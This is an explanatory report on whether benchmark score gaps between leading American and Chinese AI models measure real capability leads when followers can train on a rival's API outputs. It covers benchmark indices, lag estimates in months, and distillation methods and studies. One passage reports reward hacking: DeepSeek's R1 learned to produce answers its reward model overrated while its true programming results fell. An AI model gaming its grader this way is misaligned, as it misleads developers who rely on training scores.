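# Whether benchmark gaps reveal capability leads when rivals can distil from APIs

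## What a benchmark gap, a capability lead and distillation are

A benchmark gap is the difference between two artificial intelligence (AI) models' scores on the same test, or on an index that combines several tests. Developers, governments and commentators treat such gaps as a sign of how far one developer leads another in capability, usually expressed in months. People cite the narrow gap between American and Chinese models, for example, when they argue over whether export controls on advanced chips work.

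A benchmark gap becomes an uncertain measure of a capability lead when the developer that is behind (the follower) can question the model of the developer that is ahead (the leader) and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. A small gap might then mean that the follower has almost caught up, that its model does well on the kinds of questions that tests contain but less well elsewhere, or that its model's abilities are real but the follower could not have developed them without the leader's model.

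### How developers build and sell a model

Large language models are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. A network's response to a prompt depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers determine these weights. In the first, pre-training, the developer feeds the network a vast body of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet an assistant.

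Post-training shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on chosen examples, typically prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers. Many recent models write out long step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer.

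Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Others keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and offering access through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. A customer of a closed model therefore has query access only. Developers also typically obscure the model's reasoning trace, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading American developers founded.

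### What a score measures

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each into a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. The questions are a sample from a much larger set that the test's makers could have asked. Capability is what a model can do across a wider range of tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training or its tests.

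A benchmark has what psychologists call construct validity if its scores support claims about the capability it is meant to measure. It can lack this for mundane reasons. The American mathematics exam AIME, for example, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

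*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) compares a diligent student with a printed answer key. Both get 100 per cent on an exam, but only the student understands the material. A model whose training data included the test questions (contamination) sits somewhere between the two. Even without contamination, a model can score well and still work poorly in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" for the tendency of pre-release tests to overstate practical usefulness, because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

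Chance can also produce a gap between equally able models. If two models would each correctly answer 70 per cent of an endless supply of questions, their scores on a 200-question test can easily differ by four or five percentage points. Yet only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

A coin can illustrate two statistical terms, the p-value and the false-positive rate. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences, or about 1.1 per cent of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of getting at least that many heads if the coin is fair. Now suppose you call any coin loaded if it gives nine or more heads. You would wrongly call about 11 of every 1,000 fair coins loaded, so your rule has a false-positive rate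 of 1.1 per cent. Neither figure is the probability that a particular coin is loaded. If only one coin in a thousand is loaded, nearly all the coins you call loaded will be fair. Similarly, the false-positive rate of a statistical test for distillation is the share of independently trained models it would wrongly flag, which doesn't give the probability that a flagged model was distilled.

### A lead in points and a lead in months

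Converting a gap in points into a lead in months requires release dates. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculates the lag as D − T, where D is the date an open-weight model came out with score S and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached S. In a 17 June 2026 snapshot of an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months before GLM-5.2 came out. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points more than GLM-5.2. The gap in points depends on the best closed model's score, while the lag depends on when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's score. If Anthropic had not released Fable 5, the gap in points would have been smaller, but the lag would still have been 3.4 months.

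A benchmark gap in points does not convert to a lead in months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed the best models by three months on average, or about seven points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in data on models up to about October 2025. The ECI uses item response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate a single score for each model from many benchmarks. Seven points on the ECI are not comparable with seven points on the Artificial Analysis index, and even on one index, the number of months they represent depends on how fast the best models were improving at the time.

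The 3.4 months and Epoch AI's three months are both backward-looking lags, meaning the time since the leader's best model had the capability that the follower's best model has now. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. If the follower is G points behind, the leader has been gaining *a* points a year and the follower will gain *b* points a year, then the backward-looking lag is G/*a* years and the forward-looking lag is G/*b* years. For example, a follower ten points behind a leader that has been gaining 20 points a year has a backward-looking lag of six months. If the follower gains only ten points a year, its forward-looking lag is one year.

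In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both lags for Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. A preliminary ECI estimate of 155.5 placed it between two OpenAI models, which gave a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, whose ECI score is itself an estimate of about 161. Moonshot's own trend gave about 8.6 months and the trend for all Chinese developers gave 11. Both figures are counted from the release of Mythos Preview; counted from Kimi-K3's announcement, the longer one is less than eight months. As scaling01 acknowledges, a forward-looking lag is a forecast that rests on assumptions about the follower's future growth. It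 is easy to overlook that part of the follower's growth rate *b* may come from learning from the leader's answers.

### Two senses of distillation

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which aimed to transfer what a large network (the teacher) had learned to a small one (the student) that would be cheaper to run. An image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. A student that learns to match all these probabilities learns which things the teacher treats as similar.

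The difficulty is that a confident teacher puts nearly all the probability on one label, which leaves the rest too small to influence the training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened the teacher's output. A network computes a raw score z for each label *i* and converts the scores into probabilities q by

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a "temperature", normally 1. Suppose the raw scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.3 per cent, 0.7 per cent and almost nothing. At T = 5 they are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the student has something to learn from.

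On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when it trained alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's softened probabilities. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. They chose the correction that worked best on the test itself, which inflates the figure somewhat. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

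Today people mostly use the word for something cruder, training a weaker model on text that a stronger one has written. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, classes this as synthetic data. It notes that distillation in the technical sense is not possible through an API, which does not expose the information the student would have to match. The two senses are mathematically linked, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible answer to a prompt. There are too many answers for that, so the trainer takes one that the teacher wrote and raises the probability the student assigns to it, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the teacher's text in place of a human's.

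The follower doesn't see the other outputs the teacher might have produced. It can recover some of that information by asking the same question many times, but this takes many more queries. A reasoning trace, if the follower can get one, also reveals far more of the teacher's working than the answer alone does. Some writers use the term "distillation" even more broadly; for scaling01, it can include using a stronger model to judge a weaker model's output. From here on, distillation means training on outputs that the follower obtained by sending queries, unless otherwise specified.

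Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The same post accuses three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from Anthropic's models. The dispute is about authorisation. The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation authorised when it happens within one company or under a permissive licence, and adversarial when it involves covert access, often in breach of the provider's terms. According to Lokmat Times, a White House memorandum of April 2026 likewise accepted distillation as a recognised way to make smaller models but objected to large-scale unauthorised extraction.

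Permission matters for law and policy, but a student model learns the same thing from the leader's answers whether the follower paid for them openly or got them through a false account. Interpreting a benchmark gap requires knowing how much the follower's model learned from those answers.

### The inference from gap to lead

Someone who looks at two scores and concludes that the follower is a few months behind, and could keep up by its own efforts, relies on three premises:

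1. The difference in scores reflects a difference in capability.
2. The tests sample the capabilities that matter.
3. The follower's capability shows what it can produce without the leader.

Distillation gives a different reason to doubt each of them. Scores may stop tracking capability if training on the leader's answers teaches a model the form of a good answer, or the solutions to familiar types of problem, more thoroughly than the underlying skill. The follower's score would then rise more than its ability on unfamiliar work, and the gap would understate the lead. Michael Kratsios, who signed the White House memorandum, made a similar claim when he wrote that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026),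 adds the claim that such models perform comparably on "select benchmarks". Whether distillation has this effect is an empirical question that calls for tests developers could not prepare for.

Coverage is a separate worry, because it arises even if every score accurately measures the skill it tests. A follower chooses what to ask the leader, and if it asks mainly for the skills that popular benchmarks cover, it can close the gap on those skills and stay well behind on others. The choice of tests matters a great deal even without distillation. Moonshot AI published results for Kimi-K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 observed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools), and none tested long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Early results on FrontierMath, a set of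 hard mathematics problems, put Kimi-K3 behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

Even if a perfect set of tests confirmed that the follower's model is as capable as its scores suggest, it may have become so by learning from a better model. That origin makes no difference to someone worried about misuse, but it matters a lot to anyone asking whether the follower could overtake the leader, or what would happen if the leader cut off access. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and argues that observers are therefore wrong to take those advances as proof that export controls have failed. Anthropic supports the controls and sells the models in question, so it has a stake in the answer. Interconnects, responding to Anthropic's post, allowed that distillation can speed up a follower but doubted that it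 was crucial to these developers' post-training, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

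## How test scores are turned into a lead in months

People often quote the American lead over China in months. Shortly after the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", had put the lead at six to nine months. The article also cited Stanford University's AI Index Report, which suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the lead. No test gives a result in months, so anyone who quotes a lead in months has chosen some tests, combined the scores into a single number and decided which of the leader's past models to compare with the rival's model. Each choice can change the estimate by several months.

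### Item response theory

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to track a lead. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. After that, every good model scores near the top. Developers also report results on different tests, so two models may have few in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes "stitching" many benchmarks onto one scale. The method comes from item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

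The theory assigns each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes that level. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It is easier to work with as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging the formula gives odds of exp(α(C − D)), so each extra point of ability multiplies them by the same factor.

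Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39 per cent on it, and one with an ability of 150 should score 59 per cent. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and the same models should score 25 and 72 per cent. ARC-AGI is therefore much better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but worse at separating models far above or below it, because they all score near 100 per cent or near zero.

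Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, because none of them is known beforehand. Suppose, for example, that tests P and Q both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 73 per cent on P and 27 per cent on Q. By the formula, X's ability is ten points above P's difficulty and ten points below Q's, so Q is 20 points harder than P. Model Y has taken only Q and scored 50 per cent, so its ability equals Q's difficulty. That puts Y ten points above X and 20 points above P's difficulty, so Y should score about 88 per cent on P.

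Real scores are noisy, and no set of abilities and difficulties reproduces all of them exactly. Epoch AI therefore calculates a range of plausible values for each model and reports their average as the model's ECI, with a 90 per cent interval. To keep the estimates stable, it leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power.

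The formula uses only the difference C − D, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its result. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 157 is therefore meaningful only in terms of its distance from other scores. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point step should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

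Because the scores are calculated jointly, new results can change the scores of old models. In Epoch AI's data on models up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 9.4 points ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. In the data of 1 September 2026, the gap between them is 6.6 points. Scores from different editions of the index are therefore not directly comparable.

### Two other scales

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler form of the same theory. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated the difficulty of individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and gave every question the same slope. It weighted five fields equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Epoch AI chooses which benchmarks to include but doesn't set their weights by hand, and the benchmarks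 that best separate models have the most influence on the ECI.

Every additional 200 points on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. If the follower's model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points higher has odds of 3 to 1 and solves it 75 per cent of the time. On a harder task that the follower's model solves 10 per cent of the time (1 to 9), the stronger model has odds of 3 to 9 and solves it 25 per cent of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in odds, which is the same rule with less rounding.

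The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of test results and does not use item response theory. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran nine evaluations to produce Kimi-K3's score. An average is easier to understand than a statistical fit, but it does not account for difficulty. If two tests have equal weight, a rise from 50 to 55 per cent on one counts as much as a rise from 94 to 99 per cent on the other. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, the first rise requires a gain of two points in ability and the second requires 18.

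scaling01 makes this criticism of the index and adds that agentic tasks and short coding problems account for 58 per cent of its weight. The same analyst concedes that its rankings match users' experience well, and suggests treating it as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems right. Someone choosing a model for office work may prefer it to the ECI, but it is a weaker basis for claims about general capability.

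### From points to months

To convert a gap in points to months, you divide it by the rate at which the best score has been rising. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. At that rate, a five-point gap is about 4.3 months (5 ÷ 14 × 12).

CAISI's 200 points represent a ratio of odds, so to get a lag in months, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and fits one straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones. A model counts as frontier if it outscored every earlier model from its country. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, which CAISI put at about eight months in May 2026. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, and the two are within a point of each other in Epoch AI's September data.

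One drawback of dividing the current gap by a yearly rate is that a release by the leader widens the gap overnight. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi-K2.6, which has an ECI of 151.0. The best American model with a score at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 7.6 points higher, a lead of 6.5 months at 14 points a year. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points, or 9.2 months.

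Looking up release dates avoids this problem. Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to pass 151.0, in November 2025, which puts Kimi-K2.6 five months behind both before and after OpenAI's release. But developers release models in jumps, so a follower that scores slightly above an old model of the leader's can look months closer than one that scores slightly below it. scaling01 prefers fitted trend lines because they smooth out these jumps, but acknowledges that they can also hide a real change of pace.

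### Kimi-K3's lag

The estimated lag of Moonshot AI's next flagship, Kimi-K3, depends heavily on these choices, as the table shows. The two estimates that use Epoch AI's September 2026 score follow from the scores and dates in Epoch AI's data. The others come from scaling01, who wrote shortly after the model was announced on 16 July.

| Basis | Compared with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Nearest models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
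| Artificial Analysis index | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI (155.5) | Nearest models: GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI's September score (157.3) | Nearest models: GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's September score | Epoch AI's trend line | 5.1 |
| Forward-looking, ECI | Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 |

Kimi-K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored between two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were released 49 and 37 days before it. That puts the lag between 1.2 and 1.6 months, and scaling01 interpolated between the two scores to get a central estimate of 1.5 months. A small change in Kimi-K3's score could change this estimate a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model's 57 points as comparable to Opus 4.8 and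 GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 came out 84 days before Kimi-K3. If Kimi-K3 had scored slightly below GPT-5.5, the lag would have been up to 2.8 months.

On the ECI, Kimi-K3 is also close to Opus 4.8, with 157.3 points against 157.7. The two indices therefore place it at roughly the same level, but they give different dates for when American developers first reached that level. On the ECI, OpenAI reached it in early March with GPT-5.4 Pro. On the Artificial Analysis index, the standard version of GPT-5.4 scored about 51 points, level with GLM-5.2 and well short of Kimi-K3's 57. Much of the difference between a six-week lead and a five-month lead comes from how the two indices rate American models.

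Kimi-K3's ECI has changed twice since the first preliminary estimate, which scaling01 put at 158.3 using the Artificial Analysis score. When Epoch AI published its first results for the model, scaling01 combined them with Moonshot's own and got 155.5 (90 per cent interval 153.9 to 158.2). Epoch AI's September figure is 157.3 (interval 154.7 to 159.7). This revision does not change the nearest-model estimate, because Kimi-K3 still falls between the same two OpenAI models.

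Epoch AI's trend line for the best models passed 157.3 around 10 February 2026, 5.1 months before Moonshot announced Kimi-K3. Using the two ends of the interval for Kimi-K3's score instead gives a lag of 3.1 to 7.3 months, before allowing for uncertainty in the trend line.

The forward-looking estimate of 8.6 to 11 months depends on a converted score, because Anthropic had published a score for Mythos Preview only on its own version of the index. The trend for all Chinese developers reaches the converted score, about 161, on 7 March 2027, and Moonshot's trend reaches it on 23 December 2026. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 8.7 to 14.4 months for all Chinese developers and 7.1 to 10.6 months for Moonshot.

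These figures count from Mythos Preview's release in April. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February, and counting from then would add 1.4 months to the lead. Epoch AI's newer score for Kimi-K3 is 1.8 points higher, which shortens the lead by about a month and a half if you project forward from Kimi-K3 at the 13.8 points a year that Moonshot's models have gained. This adjustment is rough because Mythos Preview's converted score comes from an earlier edition of the index.

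The choice of index affects long-range forecasts even more. When scaling01 extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI they never caught up. thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi-K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend, which makes it hard to call the model a breakthrough. The forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* reports that the lag of open-weight models in general suddenly shrinks on the Artificial Analysis index but follows a different pattern on the ECI.

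One possible reason is that an index with a maximum of 100 makes progress look slower for developers closest to the top. scaling01 tested this by converting the scores to a scale without a maximum, and Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of improvement than the American developers. Other explanations are that following is easier than leading, that developers may train for the index's well-known tests, and that Chinese developers distil from American models. scaling01 suspects a combination, but the index scores can't be used to separate these explanations.

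### Epoch AI's estimates for China and for open-weight models

Estimates averaged over many models depend less on one lucky or unlucky release. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is not quite the same as comparing American models with Chinese ones, since some American models have open weights and some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 29 May 2026) found an average lag of four months and eight ECI points since January 2026. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months and about seven points. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap*, the 90 per cent interval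 for the newer points figure runs from seven to 11. The older figure is at the edge of that interval, so the apparent widening is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be a lead of almost seven months rather than four. Part of the discrepancy comes from uneven progress at the frontier. Between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points in five months, or about 20 points a year. At that rate, eight points take less than five months. The long-run rate is a reasonable default when only the gap in points is known, but release dates, where available, give a better estimate for a particular period.

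Measuring the lag from the first model to cross a given score also introduces a bias. If evaluators test ten closed models whose true ability is slightly below that level, one may cross it by luck, and the lag will seem to start too early. *How far behind are open models?*, another forum post, calls this a winner's curse and points out that it could favour closed models, because benchmark organisers usually test more of them. The lag of open-weight models would then look too long. The post does not estimate the size of the effect.

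### Uneven profiles, test ceilings and unreleased models

A lag on a general index averages over skills, and a model can be much closer to the leader in one skill than in another. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In October 2026, its *Open-weight models* page put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. Both lags are longer than the four-month average on the general index. The cybersecurity lag is more relevant than the general one to a government worried about cyberattacks.

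Kimi-K3's results are also uneven. It scored 1,543 points on Artificial Analysis's private test of office-type work, second only to Fable 5's 1,574, but its early results in advanced mathematics were weak.

Gaps also shrink when the tests are too easy. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. Averaging the two tests would give a gap of about 20 points, roughly half the 38-point gap on PortBench, because both models solved nearly all the mathematics problems.

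Item response theory handles this better, because a test on which every model scores near 100 per cent has little influence on their estimated abilities. But it can't supply the information that such a test lacks. For a single question, the step from 98.6 to 99.5 per cent almost triples the odds of success, which would equal nearly 200 points on CAISI's scale. Yet the difference is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. On another of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview. When existing tests become too easy for the best models, their overall scores depend on the few hard tests that remain. Fable 5's 90 per cent interval on the ECI is 6.4 points wide, equivalent to more than five months of progress.

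Every index also leaves out models that outsiders cannot test. Epoch AI has warned that the gap looks smaller than it is because closed developers tend to hold back their best models, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*. scaling01 suspects that this practice explains much of Kimi-K3's apparent success. But followers can hold models back too. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that Chinese developers quite possibly have "really, really good" models that they have not released. The published lag covers only released models, so the lag between the best models each side has built could be longer or shorter.

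None of these methods can separate broad skill from training aimed at the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and cites some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the gap between open and closed models may be larger than the ECI suggests. Including independently run tests prevents developers from reporting only their best results, but not from training for well-known tests.

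## What training on a rival's outputs transfers and what it leaves out

Training on a leader's answers can give a follower's model broad skill, narrow skill or little more than a change of style. The result depends on what the follower asks, what the answers contain and how good the follower's model already is.

### From prompts to a trained student

The follower's choice of prompts has a large effect on how well its model performs. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how best to distil reasoning into a small model. In a typical experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter student on 31,600 answers from a teacher, then tested it on mathematics, programming and science. Among 27 sources of programming questions, the best produced a student that scored 17.2 points higher on average than the worst. One or two good sources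 worked better than a mixture of 16, and hard questions worked better than random ones.

The follower then sends the prompts and stores the answers. It can ask the teacher the same question several times; Guha and colleagues settled on 16 answers per question. If the teacher is a reasoning model, each stored answer ideally includes the reasoning trace as well as the final result.

Developers then filter the answers. They usually compare them with known solutions, discard the wrong ones, and sometimes ask another closed model to tidy the grammar and layout of the rest, according to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025). Filtering may matter less than it seems, because Guha and colleagues tried many filters and none clearly beat keeping every answer.

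The last step is supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the follower has N prompts, and that the teacher answered prompt x_i with the text y_i, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The follower adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_t log p_θ(y_i,t | x_i, y_i,<t)

Here p_θ is the probability that the student assigns to token *t* of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token the student assigns a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it assigns 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the sum by making the teacher's text more probable under the student. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to distil a model available only through an API.

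The training loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true, and it weights every token equally. In a 300-word reply about a film, the director's name counts no more than any other few words. The name appears in a handful of answers, while the teacher's phrasing and layout recur in thousands. A student can therefore reduce its loss a good deal by learning how the teacher writes, even if it learns few of the facts.

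### What the teacher's text leaves out

Asking the same question repeatedly is a slow way to recover the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that at one point in an answer the teacher assigns 60 per cent to "therefore", 30 per cent to "so" and the rest to other tokens. Each sample shows the follower only the token that was picked, so it would need about 100 samples to estimate the 60 per cent with a standard error of five percentage points. This works only near the start of an answer, because the samples soon diverge. Several hundred tokens in, the preceding text is different in every sample, and the follower has only one observation of what the teacher writes after each version.

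Fine-tuning on the teacher's text has another weakness. During training, the student continues text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes that the teacher would rarely make. On-policy distillation deals with this by training on the student's own attempts. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher's network computes the probability, q, of each token in that answer. A common loss for an answer y is

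Σ_t [log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) − log q(y_t | x, y_<t)]

averaged over many answers that the student writes. The tokens that add most are those to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one, so the student gets a correction at the point where it goes wrong.

Distilling on text that the student wrote normally requires more than query access, because the follower needs the teacher's probabilities for that text and a closed model's API does not normally provide them. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) adds that the standard methods assume a shared vocabulary, meaning that both models split text into the same tokens.

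Researchers have found partial substitutes that use text alone. *SODA* describes one in which the follower trains a second model to score the teacher's answers above the student's, then rewards the student for answers that this model scores highly. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a rubric-based method, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the student. The student's scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems rose by 21 to 41 points. Its scores on tests of science, health advice and instruction-following rose by less than two points, although it already scored above 83 per cent on two of those three. The researchers had switched off Qwen3-4B's "thinking" mode for long reasoning, so part of the gain in mathematics may have come from abilities the student already had.

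*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) more directly compared imitation with learning from the student's own attempts. During training on long tasks, the student could ask a closed model for advice. After training to imitate the adviser's responses, the student succeeded without the adviser 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 59.8 per cent after training on scores of its own attempts. A follower with only query access can therefore get some of the benefit of on-policy distillation, though the training process is more complicated.

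### Generating tasks, cleaning data and grading

A follower can also use the leader's model to write new tasks, remove errors and duplicates from training data, and grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Guha and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write some of their questions and rate the difficulty of others. Interconnects describes most such use as rather benign, since developers spend many tokens refining data they already have.

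Grading may be more valuable, because it can help where a program cannot check the answer. CNAS points out that anyone can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable grader can judge whether a model has correctly converted a whole codebase to another programming language.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, shows how grading by a model works. To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a separate reward model on 66,000 of these pairs and used the reward model to score R1's answers.

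The paper also reports a run in which the reward model's score kept rising while R1's results on programming contests fell. R1 had learned to produce answers that the reward model overrated, a failure known as reward hacking. A stronger grader might be harder to fool, but it would cost more. DeepSeek used about 5.3 million answers (512 per step for 10,400 steps) to train R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned by reinforcement learning alone. Many of those answers were thousands of tokens long. A program graded them cheaply, but a follower that sent them all to a rival's best model to grade would face a large bill and be easy to notice.

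### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT looked more successful than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

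On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 per cent before training on ChatGPT's outputs and 15 per cent after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Models trained this way also did not improve on a broad knowledge exam or a programming test, and adding more conversations to the training data did not help.

The models trained on ChatGPT's outputs had learned its style. When ChatGPT used a list, the open model also used one in 13 per cent of cases before training and 81 per cent after training on 150 million tokens. A second sample from ChatGPT itself did so in 83 per cent. GPT-4 rated 57 per cent of the open model's answers as authoritative in tone before training and 98 per cent afterwards. In one example, the trained model explained a machine-learning concept with the same structure and confidence as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely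 wrong. Raters without the expertise or time to check could easily miss such errors.

Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT examples from a set of ten questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and had it write 6,000 more. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27 per cent, closing seven of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. The seven-billion-parameter model rose from 17 to 22 per cent, closing five of 14. A follower that targets a particular test can therefore gain far more from a few thousand queries than one that tries to copy everything.

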